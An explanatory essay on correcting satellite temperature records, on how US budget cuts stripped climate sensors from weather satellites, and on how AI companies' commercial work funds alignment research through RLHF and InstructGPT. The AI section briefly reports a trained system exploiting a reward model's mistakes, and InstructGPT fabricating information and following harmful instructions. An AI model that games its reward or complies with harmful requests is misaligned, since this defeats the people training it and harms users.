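Oxygen absorbs microwaves as well as emitting them, so the height of the air that a satellite measures depends on the frequency. The signal comes mostly from high up at frequencies that oxygen absorbs strongly, because emission from low altitudes is absorbed before it reaches space, and more of it comes from lower down when absorption is weak. Each channel of a sounder therefore gives an average temperature for a layer many kilometres thick.

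The satellite channel that matters most for climate gets its strongest signal from a height of about 7 kilometres. But Mears and Wentz report in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements* that 10 to 15 percent of the signal comes from the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. The stratosphere is cooling, which hides much of the warming below.

Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) found a way to reduce this problem. The sounder scans from side to side, and near the edges of the scan it looks through more air, so the signal there comes from slightly higher up. Subtracting the outer views from the inner ones gives an estimate for the lower atmosphere:

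*T*(lower) = 4 × *T*(inner) − 3 × *T*(outer)

If the whole atmosphere warms by 1 °C, the estimate rises by 1 °C. But an error of 0.01 °C in the outer views alone causes an error of 0.03 °C in the estimate, in the opposite direction.

### Why a forecast tolerates errors that ruin a trend

A forecaster needs to know where the warm and cold air is today. Temperatures across a weather map can differ by tens of degrees, so an error of 0.1 °C hardly matters. If a sounder always reads too warm, the forecasting centre can compare it with weather balloons and other satellites, subtract the difference, and revise the correction a month later. A climate trend depends on comparing readings that different satellites took decades apart, and scientists can't recalibrate a satellite that stopped working in 1987.

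Suppose the air warms by 0.2 °C per decade and two satellites measure it in turn, for ten years each. At the same air temperature, the second reads 0.1 °C colder than the first, and nobody notices. A step of size *d* halfway through a record of length *L* changes the slope of the best-fitting straight line by 1.5*d*/*L*. Here that is 1.5 × (−0.1) ÷ 2, or −0.075 °C per decade. The measured trend is therefore 0.125 °C per decade, more than a third below the true trend.

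An offset of 0.27 °C would hide the warming completely. To meet the requirement of 0.02 °C per decade, scientists would have to know the offset to within about 0.03 °C. A longer record reduces the effect of any single error, but it requires more satellites and therefore more handovers. One current record had combined data from 15 satellites by 2016.

Data from the tropics show the same contrast between short and long periods. Theory predicts that the lower atmosphere there should warm and cool about 1.3 times as much as the surface. *Amplification of Surface Temperature Trends and Variability in the Tropical Atmosphere* (Santer, Wigley and colleagues, 2005) found that climate models and both satellite records then available agreed with this prediction from month to month. Over the two decades to 1999, only one of the satellite records did. The other showed the air cooling above a warming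 surface. Santer and colleagues thought that errors in the data were a more plausible explanation than a failure of the models, because small errors introduced when one satellite replaces another barely affect monthly changes but can distort a trend over decades.

### Sinking orbits

Before Spencer and Christy's work, only balloons had measured temperatures high in the atmosphere, according to NASA. Their first satellite series covered 1979 to 1988, and Spencer told reporters that "we saw no long term warming or cooling trend", the Bangor Daily News reported. By 1995 the series showed a cooling of 0.05 °C per decade, while surface thermometers showed a warming of 0.13 °C per decade. The climate scientist James Hurrell noted that some people were using the satellite record as "proof" that global warming was not happening.

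In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a research company in California, found that much of the apparent cooling came from the satellites losing height. According to Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*, friction with the thin upper atmosphere was pulling them down by an average of 1.2 kilometres a year, and faster when the Sun was active.

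From a lower orbit, a satellite's outer views pass through the atmosphere at a less slanting angle and pick up emission from lower, warmer air. Wentz and Schabel calculated that this added a false warming of 0.052 °C per decade to the outer views and 0.008 to the inner ones. In the formula, these errors produce a false cooling of about 0.12 °C per decade (4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052). Removing it changed the trend from −0.05 to +0.07. The satellites had sunk by only about 20 kilometres in 17 years, which mattered little for forecasting.

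Christy agreed that the effect was real but told Down To Earth that three other factors offset it, leaving a cooling of 0.01 °C per decade. At the time, Christy had not published those calculations.

### Drifting overpass times

Most of the satellites also drifted in local time. If a satellite passes over a place at two in the afternoon when it is new and at five a few years later, it records a cooling that comes only from the change in time of day. The error is largest over land, where temperatures change most between day and night.

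To correct for drift in the local time of a satellite's measurements, scientists need to know how the temperature of the atmospheric layer changes through the day. Spencer and Christy estimated this from the scan itself, since the satellite views one side of its path at a slightly later local time than the other. In 2005 Mears and Wentz, both at Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), identified two faults in the method. One was that it worked only if any constant tilt of the satellite was less than a tenth of what the specifications allowed, a precision that forecasting had never required.

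The method also combined views from different times as if they had been taken at the same time. Mears and Wentz gave the example of air that warms everywhere by 1 °C an hour. The views on one side are taken about 20 minutes before the view straight down, so they should give a temperature 0.33 °C lower. The formula instead gives a temperature 0.61 °C higher, because it subtracts the earliest views.

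Mears and Wentz took the daily cycle from a climate model instead and found warming of 0.19 °C per decade for 1979 to 2003, more than twice UAH's 0.087. UAH accepted the criticism, and Christy (2007) used a corrected version. Its trend of 0.125 was higher but still well below that of RSS.

The climate model was imperfect too. Mears and Wentz (2017), in *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset*, compared drifting satellites with others that use their engines to keep a constant overpass time. Differences remained over land, so they adjusted the model's daily cycle until the satellites' measurements agreed better. This raised the RSS trend by about 30 percent.

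The third main group, NOAA's satellite research centre STAR, rebuilt its record in 2023, which lowered its trend by more than a third, according to *Tropospheric temperature* by Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues. The table gives the trends in °C per decade. Periods and areas differ from row to row, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Revision | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
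| Wentz and Schabel correct for sinking orbits, 1998 | 1979–1995 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| UAH corrects its daily-drift error, 2005 | 1979–2003 | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| RSS adjusts the daily cycle, 2017 | 1979–2016 | 0.134 | 0.174 |
| UAH rebuilds its record, 2017 | 1979–2012, at balloon sites | 0.201 | 0.145 |
| STAR rebuilds its record, 2023 | 1979–2021 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The corrections of 1998 and 2005 raised the trend, but later ones have both raised and lowered it. At the balloon sites, UAH showed more warming than RSS before the two groups' 2017 revisions and much less afterwards.

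### Offsets between satellites

Researchers estimate the offset between two satellites by comparing their readings while both are working. Sometimes this overlap was short, such as the roughly three months between NOAA-9 and its successor, NOAA-10.

Each sounder is also calibrated against a hot target on board, but its readings still vary with the target's temperature, probably because the electronics do not respond in exact proportion to the signal. Researchers have to use the same overlaps to work out a correction for each instrument. The calculated correction for NOAA-9 is unrealistically large, so Mears and Wentz shrink it towards zero by an amount they have to choose.

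The most troublesome handover is from NOAA-14 to NOAA-15, which carried a newer type of sounder. While both were flying, their readings drifted apart for unknown reasons. Zou points out that when two satellites disagree, either or both could be wrong. Comparison with a third satellite can show which is wrong, but the RSS record had only these two from the end of 1998 to the summer of 2002. RSS uses data from both, while UAH leaves out some of the NOAA-14 data.

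Mears and Wentz tested how much such choices affect their own result, a trend of 0.174 °C per decade for 1979 to 2016.

| Choice | Lowest trend | Highest trend |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly to limit the NOAA-9 correction | 0.159 | 0.177 |
| Which climate model supplies the first estimate of the daily cycle | 0.162 | 0.174 |
| Whether to use NOAA-15 after 2011 | 0.163 | 0.174 |
| How to combine NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 | 0.163 | 0.181 |

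They describe these choices as somewhat arbitrary and say others may be equally reasonable. Most of the alternatives would have lowered the trend, but no single one by more than 0.015 °C per decade, so none comes close to explaining why RSS shows about 0.06 °C per decade more warming than the other groups.

### Which trend is right

RSS found warming of 0.20 °C per decade for 1981 to 2022, while UAH and STAR found 0.13 to 0.14, according to a comparison on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2023). UAH's latest figure is 0.16 °C per decade for January 1979 to May 2026, with 0.22 over land and 0.13 over the oceans (Spencer, 2026).

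The agreement between STAR and UAH may be weak evidence for the lower warming rate, even though it puts two groups against one. The Fraser Institute's *The important climate study you didn't hear about*, an opinion article from a Canadian think tank, welcomed STAR's revision because it brought the two records together and widened the gap with climate models. RealClimate calls the agreement "somewhat coincidental". STAR shows more warming than UAH until about 1988, less until 2000 and slightly more since, and these differences happen to cancel.

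Mears and Wentz compared their satellite trend and UAH's with four weather balloon records for 1979 to 2012. All four balloon trends fell between the two satellite trends, so the comparison does not settle which is more accurate. The balloon records also have problems, because the instruments and launch times have changed repeatedly.

Water vapour gives a more independent check. Warmer air holds more of it, and over the tropical oceans vapour should rise by about 6.2 percent per degree of warming if relative humidity stays constant. Other microwave instruments have measured the vapour since the late 1980s. Dividing its rise by the rise in temperature gives 12.9 percent per degree with UAH's temperatures and 8.3 percent with those of RSS. Both results are above 6.2 percent, which suggests that both records show too little warming in the tropics and that UAH's is further off. This favours RSS,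 but less strongly than the difference between the two results suggests, because RSS also produced the vapour record, Mears and Wentz call their estimate of that record's error crude, and the test covers only the tropical oceans.

The higher rate therefore has somewhat better physical support, but the evidence is too weak to rule out the lower one. The warming itself is not in doubt, because even the lowest of the three trends is more than six times the required stability.

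### What a climate instrument would do differently

A satellite designed for climate would carry enough fuel to hold its height and its overpass time, which would prevent two of the three main errors. Zou averages measurements from four satellites with stable orbits, most of them weather satellites, and estimates that they can measure a trend to within 0.01 °C per decade, half the error the standard allows. The old satellites therefore drifted because of how their owners chose to fly them, and a weather agency can avoid this drift without a climate budget.

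An instrument can degrade even when its satellite's orbit is stable. The sounder on NASA's research satellite Aqua, one of Zou's four satellites, began to degrade in about 2010, and Mears and Wentz discard its later data. A climate instrument would therefore need a better calibration reference than the hot target on the weather sounders. If engineers could set the reference to several accurately known temperatures, they could measure faults in the electronics directly in orbit instead of inferring them from other satellites.

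Launch dates also affect the accuracy of climate measurements. A weather agency can wait until a satellite fails to replace it, since forecasts need only one that works. Privette, Bates and Karl warn in *Climate Goal Impacts & Possible Mitigations with a Certified NPOESS* that some climate sensors cannot reach the accuracy they need unless scientists calibrate them in orbit against their predecessors. A climate programme would therefore launch each replacement while the old satellite still works.

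An instrument built to measure climate does not always need its own satellite. The National Research Council's *Ensuring the Climate Record from the NPOESS and GOES-R Spacecraft* recommended a microwave instrument designed for climate after the government cancelled a more ambitious one planned for its weather satellites. The recommended instrument would have measured sea temperature, ice and water vapour, but not air temperature. The committee was willing to fly it on a separate satellite or in spare space on someone else's, and thought it could be considerably simpler than the weather instrument.

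None of this was available in 1978. If climate scientists had waited for their own satellite, as asteroid researchers waited for NEO Surveyor, they would have no global microwave measurements from the years before its launch, and no later instrument could supply them. The weather service also kept replacing its satellites because forecasters needed them, so the record is more continuous than a single climate mission could have made it.

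The borrowed readings still cost money to use. NOAA's climate programme and later NASA's earth science division paid RSS to work on the corrections, and UAH and STAR did much of the same work separately. The duplication was worthwhile because a rival group found the errors of 1998 and 2005. But more analysis can only partly make up for an overlap that was too short or a calibration that nobody checked at the time.

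## What happens to climate instruments when a weather satellite budget is cut

Forecasters need microwave sounder readings every day, but many other climate measurements matter much less to them. In 2006 and again in 2025, US officials removed the instruments for such measurements from planned weather satellites, giving priority to the instruments they considered essential to forecasting.

These decisions support the warning that hazard research gets lower priority when the host budget is short. However, separate missions did not reliably do better. Of the measurements officials dropped in 2006, sea level was in one of the strongest positions six years later because it had its own satellites and European partners. But two other sensors were lost when the rocket carrying a separate NASA satellite failed.

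### How climate sensors joined a weather programme

The United States had operated separate civil and military weather satellites in polar orbits since the 1960s. In May 1994 a presidential directive merged the two programmes to save money, creating the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS). According to *Environmental Satellites* (Powner 2008), GAO testimony to Congress, planners first intended NPOESS only for weather and later added the task of continuing important climate records.

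NOAA and the Department of Defense shared the programme's cost. NASA had pioneered many of the climate measurements, but it paid only for specific technology projects and studies. In Senate testimony titled *U.S Weather and Environmental Satellites*, the climate scientist Busalacchi (2007) pointed out that NOAA and the military had compatible priorities for weather but not for climate, and described the needs of climate researchers as "effectively piggybacked" on those of forecasters. Even before the cuts, the programme had not budgeted properly for the calibration, archiving and repeated analysis that a climate record requires.

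### The 2006 review

NPOESS was originally expected to cost $6.5 billion for six satellites. By November 2005, GAO estimated that the cost had passed $10 billion, and the main imaging sensor had serious technical problems. The US Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress when a major defence programme is expected to exceed its current budget by 15 percent. At 25 percent, the secretary must certify that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative offers equal military capability, that the new cost estimate is reasonable and that the managers can control costs. NPOESS passed the 25 percent mark in November 2005, so it had to be certified under these four criteria, none of which concerned climate.

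The Department of Defense certified a smaller programme in June 2006, with the agreement of NOAA and NASA. Powner compares it with the plan it replaced, whose estimated cost had already risen.

| | Before June 2006 | After June 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $8.4 billion, to 2020 | $12.5 billion, to 2026 |
| Satellites | 6 | 4 |
| Orbits | 3 | 2, with European satellites covering the third |
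| Instruments | 13 | 9 |
| Data products | 55 | 39, of which 6 were of lower quality |
| First launch | November 2009 | January 2013 |

The cost per satellite, including launch, operations and data processing, rose from about $1.1 billion in the original plan to $3.1 billion. Part of that increase came from running the programme for eight more years.

Officials divided the sensors into "core" and "secondary" to decide which to keep. Core sensors supplied data for numerical weather prediction, the computer modelling behind modern forecasts. NOAA's administrator told Congress that the programme would not buy the secondary ones, according to the National Research Council's *Options to Ensure the Climate Record from the NPOESS and GOES-R Spacecraft* (2008). A cheap sensor vital to climate research could therefore rank below an expensive one that slightly improved forecasts.

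### The sensors that officials removed

Two groups from the agencies ranked the lost sensors for possible restoration. In August 2006, a group representing users at all three agencies considered eight sensors. A group from NASA and NOAA ranked six by their importance to climate in January 2007. In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, sorted the lost climate measurements into four tiers, with Tier 1 the most important. The table covers the five sensors that Busalacchi lists as climate sensors.

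| Sensor | What it measured | Rank for all users | Rank for climate | 2008 tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total solar irradiance sensor | Energy arriving from the Sun | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Earth radiation budget sensor | Sunlight and heat leaving the Earth | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Radar altimeter | Height of the sea surface | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Limb sensor of the ozone suite | Ozone at different heights | 4 | 4 | 3 |
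| Aerosol polarimetry sensor | Fine particles and droplets in the air | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The top two sensors for climate ranked only fifth and sixth for users in general. Short-term weather forecasts depend very little on either, but climate scientists need the solar sensor to distinguish natural from human causes of warming, and the radiation sensor to measure how much energy the Earth returns to space. Both measurements had continued for more than 28 years.

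Officials also cancelled a large microwave imager, which ranked second for users and fifth for climate. It was designed to measure sea-surface wind, rain and soil moisture, among other things. The programme immediately planned a simpler replacement, which got money because the measurements were useful to forecasters. Officials also cut some military equipment, including a sensor to detect attacks on the satellite.

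The programme would build each satellite with enough room and power for the missing climate sensors, and would pay to install and test them, but another sponsor would have to buy them. NOAA's administrator also said that the programme would spend any savings from contract negotiations on the sensors, but it had just overrun by more than 25 percent and was unlikely to have much left over.

### The 2008 ranking and the sensors restored

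The 2008 committee scored each measurement on nine questions, including whether a gap would damage the record, how much the measurement reduced uncertainty about the climate, and whether a foreign satellite could supply it. The committee weighted the questions equally and averaged its members' scores. NASA and NOAA had given extra weight to avoiding gaps, and the committee said this largely explained why its ranking differed from theirs. It may also explain why the solar sensor fell from first place in the agencies' ranking to Tier 2 in the committee's.

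The committee left cost out of its 2008 ranking because nobody had given it any figures. It ranked the sensors only by their value to climate science, and the 2006 cuts had given priority to weather, so neither the ranking nor the cuts were based on which sensors offered the most for their price.

For sea level, the committee recommended separate satellites rather than restoring the cancelled altimeter to NPOESS. The NPOESS satellites would have passed over each place at the same local time of day, which makes it hard to separate tides from slower changes in sea level. An altimeter on them would have been a poor substitute for the existing series of dedicated satellites. Many participants at a 2007 workshop wanted climate sensors in general to fly separately because they thought the NPOESS office paid too little attention to climate needs.

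By May 2008 the programme's executive committee, made up of the heads of NOAA and NASA and an Air Force under secretary, had restored three sensors. It put the ozone sensor and an existing radiation sensor on a demonstration satellite, and the solar sensor on the first NPOESS satellite. Powner warned that the agencies had no firm plans for most of the data after 2015. A sensor needed a sponsor about six years before launch, so the empty places would not stay available for long.

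Removing climate sensors did not save NPOESS, the host programme. Its estimated cost had reached $14 billion by 2010, according to Physics Today's *US needs long term strategy for climate satellite program says GAO*. In February of that year the White House decided to split it back into civil and military programmes, as GAO's *Environmental Satellites* records, and the restored solar sensor was again without a satellite.

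### The gaps that followed

A later National Academies committee reported that the demonstration satellite had reached orbit in October 2011 with the ozone and radiation sensors aboard. As of January 2012, NOAA planned another radiation sensor for 2017, but its next ozone sensor of this type would not fly until 2019 or later. Congress had given the civil successor to NPOESS only $382 million of the $1.06 billion planned for 2011, which delayed the program's first satellite.

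A rocket failure in 2011 destroyed Glory, a separate NASA satellite carrying the aerosol sensor and a solar monitor. The record of the Sun's output, which began in 1978, then depended on an ageing NASA satellite with battery trouble. The committee thought a gap in the record was likely because nobody had found money to fly the sensor removed from NPOESS.

Piggybacking had endangered the solar record, but it also helped to rescue it. NOAA and the Air Force considered launching a spare solar monitor on another satellite, and an Air Force satellite carried it into orbit in November 2013. A new solar sensor reached the International Space Station in 2017.

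The committee called sea level monitoring "a bit of a success story". A series of research satellites from NASA and the French space agency had gradually become a long-term programme with NOAA and Europe's weather satellite organisation, EUMETSAT. But American budget cuts threatened to delay the next satellite, Jason-3, which launched in January 2016 instead of 2014. A dedicated series with several owners was better protected than a sensor on NPOESS, but it still depended on each owner's budget.

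### The order for a weather-only programme

Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) is NOAA's plan to replace its current geostationary weather satellites in the 2030s. Geostationary satellites stay above fixed points on the equator, so they can watch the same region continuously. The Congressional Research Service's *NOAA's Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) Satellite Program and Issues for Congress* (2026) describes how NOAA chose five instruments after consulting thousands of users about weather, oceans, coasts and climate. The Commerce Department approved the programme in December 2022, with six satellites and a cost of $19.6 billion to 2055.

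In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) told NOAA to cancel all the main contracts and start again. The *2026 Passback Agency Funding Highlights*, an internal OMB document, called the cost unsustainable and set a limit of $12 billion for four satellites. It also required the new programme to serve "exclusively" NOAA's weather data needs. The status of the instruments by July 2026 was as follows.

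| Instrument | Main use | Contract, $ million | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imager | Pictures of storms, fires and smoke | 621 | Kept |
| Sounder | Temperature and moisture at different heights | 387 | Kept |
| Lightning mapper | Storm and hurricane warnings | 313 | Dropped |
| Air-composition instrument | Ozone, smoke and other pollutants | 262 | Dropped |
| Ocean-colour instrument | Algae, fisheries and water quality | 371 | Dropped |

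Congress intervened in January 2026, mainly on behalf of forecasting. The administration had planned to put the sounder on only two of the four satellites. In the explanation of its 2026 spending law, Congress required an imager and a sounder on all four, with data at least as good as the present satellites provide. NOAA could consider further instruments only if they fitted under the lower cost limit. In 2023 and 2024, the two previous years for which the Congressional Research Service lists instructions on the ocean colour instrument, Congress had told NOAA to work with NASA on it.

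NOAA adopted the new GeoXO design in April 2026 and estimated its cost at $11.9 billion, though later reporting puts it at $13 billion. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) quotes GAO's finding that it is "unclear" whether GeoXO will match the current satellites.

### How much the dropped instruments would have saved

The contracts for the air and ocean instruments total $633 million, which is 3 percent of the original programme cost and 8 percent of the $7.7 billion that NOAA expected to save. These percentages understate the instruments' full cost because the contracts do not cover everything needed to launch and operate them until 2055. The contract figures are also uncertain, since Payload's *NOAA’s Weather Sat Do-Over Starts With Less* cites internal documents that put the two contracts at $852 million.

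The two instruments account for 17 percent of the $3.75 billion in contracts for all five instruments and the satellites. If they had also accounted for 17 percent of every other cost, dropping them would have saved about $3.3 billion, or 43 percent of the total reduction. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true share is probably much lower because NOAA needs most of the ground stations and rockets for forecasting anyway.

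Cutting satellites also accounted for a large part of the saving. A 2023 audit estimated that one of the two satellites NOAA later dropped would have cost $866 million over its life, more than both instrument contracts. The air instrument was going to share those two satellites with the sounder, so dropping them also affected the remaining sensors. Every satellite now has to carry both a sounder and an imager, each about the size of a small car. Adding a sensor costs little only while the host satellite has room for it, and a smaller host may have none.

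### Whether the cuts were about climate

Freedman reported for CNN in *Trump admin strips ocean and air pollution monitoring from next-gen weather satellites* that officials wanted to reduce costs but also believed some instruments were for studying climate change. Two leading Democrats on the House science committee went further and accused the White House of wanting "to blind the country to climate change" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Lofgren and Amo Demand Answers After GAO Report*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service found no public NOAA document that gave climate use as the reason for the cuts.

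The loss of the lightning mapper is evidence against a purely anti-climate explanation for the cuts. The mapper is a weather instrument, and the present satellites already carry one. In *Government Accountability Office releases report on NOAA’s geostationary satellite program*, meteorologist Gerard (2026) considers it the most worrying loss because it shows lightning over the ocean, including in hurricanes, where ground detectors are less useful. Asteroid researchers also use the present mappers to find fireballs, so they too could lose a source of data when those satellites retire.

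But OMB treated the instruments differently. It kept the imager and allowed a sounder if there was enough money. For a lightning mapper, it also required a study showing that the benefits exceeded the costs. NOAA would have to show that a mapper would save more lives than the same sum spent on ground detectors. OMB excluded the air and ocean instruments without such a test, on the grounds that they were not weather instruments.

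The ocean instrument might have done well in a cost-benefit test. Payload cites a forecast that it would save $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion over its lifetime just by reducing the harm toxic algae do to fish populations. That is roughly six to nine times the value of its contract, though the instrument's full cost would have been higher than the contract. NOAA's assessment of the air instrument found benefits for both weather and climate, and forecasters could have used it to warn people about toxic wildfire smoke.

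The programme therefore shrank because of cost, but the weather-only rule kept these two instruments from competing for what remained. In 2022, GeoXO's official justification included air quality and the oceans. OMB later narrowed the programme's purpose to weather, much as NIAID's leaders narrowed that institute's aims in 2026, and the two instruments became extras. Researchers who share a budget therefore have to worry about the host's mission being redefined as well as about cost overruns.

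### Whether the sensors would have existed without the host

Agencies might never have planned some of these sensors without a weather satellite to carry them, and ocean colour is a plausible example. NOAA had planned a coastal imager for its present geostationary satellites but cancelled it in 2006, after the programme's estimated cost nearly doubled. The 2008 committee placed the imager in the lowest tier for climate and suggested that the agencies consider it for its other uses. When NOAA tried again, it planned the new instrument for another weather satellite programme, GeoXO. Ocean researchers lost both planned instruments, but they might not have got approval for a satellite of their own either time.

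The reply is weaker for NPOESS, because NASA missions had already measured sunlight, ozone, the Earth's heat and sea level, and researchers expected NPOESS to continue those records. A 2005 report had discussed moving measurements to NPOESS from missions that NASA had cancelled or scaled back. Busalacchi compared the handover from NASA to NOAA to a relay race in which nobody was waiting for the baton. A promised place on a host satellite can make a separate mission seem unnecessary, and researchers may end up with neither.

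Still, a separate mission would have needed its own budget. NASA indefinitely postponed CLARREO, a mission designed for climate measurements, after its estimated cost tripled. OMB's 2025 document also proposed cutting NOAA's research office, which ran climate, weather and ocean laboratories, by 74 percent from its 2024 level. The National Weather Service would have kept its operating budget. Officials who wanted less climate research would have found it easy to cut a climate project with its own budget, whereas a sensor that forecasters also needed had some protection.

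### Europe's separately owned sensors

In Europe, a weather satellite and an instrument it carries can belong to different organisations. EUMETSAT, which belongs to 30 European countries, runs the weather satellites. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, has its own budget and supplies some of them with instruments developed with the European Space Agency. Sentinel-4 was launched on a geostationary weather satellite in July 2025 and monitors air pollution over Europe every hour. Sentinel-5 followed in August on a polar weather satellite, from which it can observe the whole world every day.

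Sentinel-4 does for Europe much of what the cancelled GeoXO air instrument would have done for the United States. It reached orbit the same summer the American cancellation became public.

Separate ownership removes one of the main reasons to cut a hosted sensor. In the invented example, the weather satellite overran by 40, and its managers could recover all of it by dropping the climate sensor. If another budget had bought the sensor, dropping it would save the weather agency almost nothing, and the managers would have to find the money elsewhere. They might still want the sensor's space or power.

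A separate budget does not protect a sensor from its host's delays. Sentinel-4 was held up for years because its host weather satellite was late. But the sensor's owner can use that budget to pay for a temporary alternative. Copernicus launched Sentinel-5 Precursor as a separate satellite in 2017, partly to avoid a gap in measurements before Sentinel-5 was ready.

Separate ownership of climate sensors helps only if the owner has a dependable budget. After 2006, NPOESS offered terms close to Europe's. It would carry the climate sensors and pay to install them if somebody else bought them. The difference was that no American agency had both the duty to maintain climate records and the money to do so, as Busalacchi told the Senate. Sponsors restored a few sensors one at a time and left others without a long-term plan.

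Europe's arrangement has not yet faced an order like OMB's. It would probably be harder to reverse, because the European Union sets its main spending limits for seven years at a time and no single member government can cancel Copernicus. But the members could decide together not to pay to replace the current instruments when they wear out.

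## How far alignment research is paid for by AI companies' commercial work

Unlike a sensor on a weather satellite, much alignment research has no separate price, because it is also product development.

AI companies' commercial budgets support alignment research in three ways. The companies develop training methods that serve both alignment and their products, and they pay in-house safety teams from revenue and investment. Outside researchers also rely on them for models, computing credits or grants.

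In one large sample of publications, about a third of the safety papers came from companies. It is much harder to say what share of its own spending a company devotes to safety research, because that depends on whether training a model to please its users counts.

### How people's preferences train a model

The main example of a method with both purposes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as safety research. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. For a task such as cleaning a table, a simple formula may reward behaviour that nobody wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this problem to concerns that AI systems' objectives might not match human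 values. It also noted that solving the problem would let reinforcement learning handle many more tasks, so the work had a capabilities purpose from the start.

In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict the person's choices. The system then trains to earn high scores, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips for comparison. Without fresh comparisons, the system can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

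If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

*P*(A) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

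### InstructGPT and the move into products

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word on web pages. This was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, but most of the prompts came from the company's customers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

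The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, and GPT-3 in 41 percent. The training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more when prompted to be as biased as possible.

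The last two training stages for the largest model used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues, an alignment team, concluded that spending more on alignment was better value than building larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. Besides this commercial argument, they had a research one, since several proposals for aligning superhuman systems build on the same method. They acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with such systems.

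Companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before deploying them. Ouyang and colleagues said their own work differed in its purpose, which was to advance alignment in general. Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of work apart, because the procedure may be identical.

OpenAI was already using these models in its commercial service, and it trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) says that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

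*InstructionCP* (2024) describes several newer methods that have supplemented the original one. Direct Preference Optimization, from 2023, trains the language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from 2024, replaces the comparisons with a judgment of whether each answer is desirable. Companies have also used AI models in place of some human judges. All these methods can lower the cost of both improving a product and doing alignment research.

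### Safety teams and outside researchers

An in-house safety team has its own staff, but its money comes from the same investors and customers that fund the rest of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

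When an AI company merges its safety and research teams, outsiders may find it harder to tell which staff work on safety, and so to count them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

Outside researchers can depend on companies without taking their money. For *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), five independent researchers tested up to 22 models through online services. Other people can reanalyse the saved results but may not be able to repeat the tests exactly, because providers can change the models. Two of the safety measures also relied on OpenAI models to grade the answers.

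University research may involve closer ties to companies. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) has three authors from Microsoft Research, and Desai did part of the work as an intern there. Another author acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as well as public agencies. Companies also bring in outsiders temporarily. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

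Direct industry funding appears to be less common than these other ties. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded 9 percent of papers at top AI conferences in 2022, down from 11 percent in 2020. Those figures cover all AI research, and a paper that only uses a company's model does not count as industry-funded.

### Counts of papers and people

Most counts cover AI safety as a whole, not just alignment research. Strauss and colleagues included any paper on generative AI that identified or reduced harms or made models more reliable. Between January 2020 and March 2025, they found 383 such papers from five companies, 33 percent of the total, and 795 from six American universities. Dividing each paper among its authors' institutions raises the companies' share to about 36 percent.

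The sample probably overstates the companies' share, because it covers most of the leading American AI companies but only six universities. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examined 774 companies and academic institutions and counted their papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Industry contributed 1,425 papers, or 22 percent. The count covers all foundation model research, so it is only a rough guide to safety research.

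Both counts exclude research that companies don't publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), an earlier review, lists unpublished research as a limitation of its method. The omission may be growing, since Strauss and colleagues found some signs that institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

Judging by citations, companies seem to have more influence than their share of papers implies. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues used, companies wrote 30 percent of generative AI papers but received 60 percent of the citations. That count leaves out the main InstructGPT paper, whose roughly 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters.

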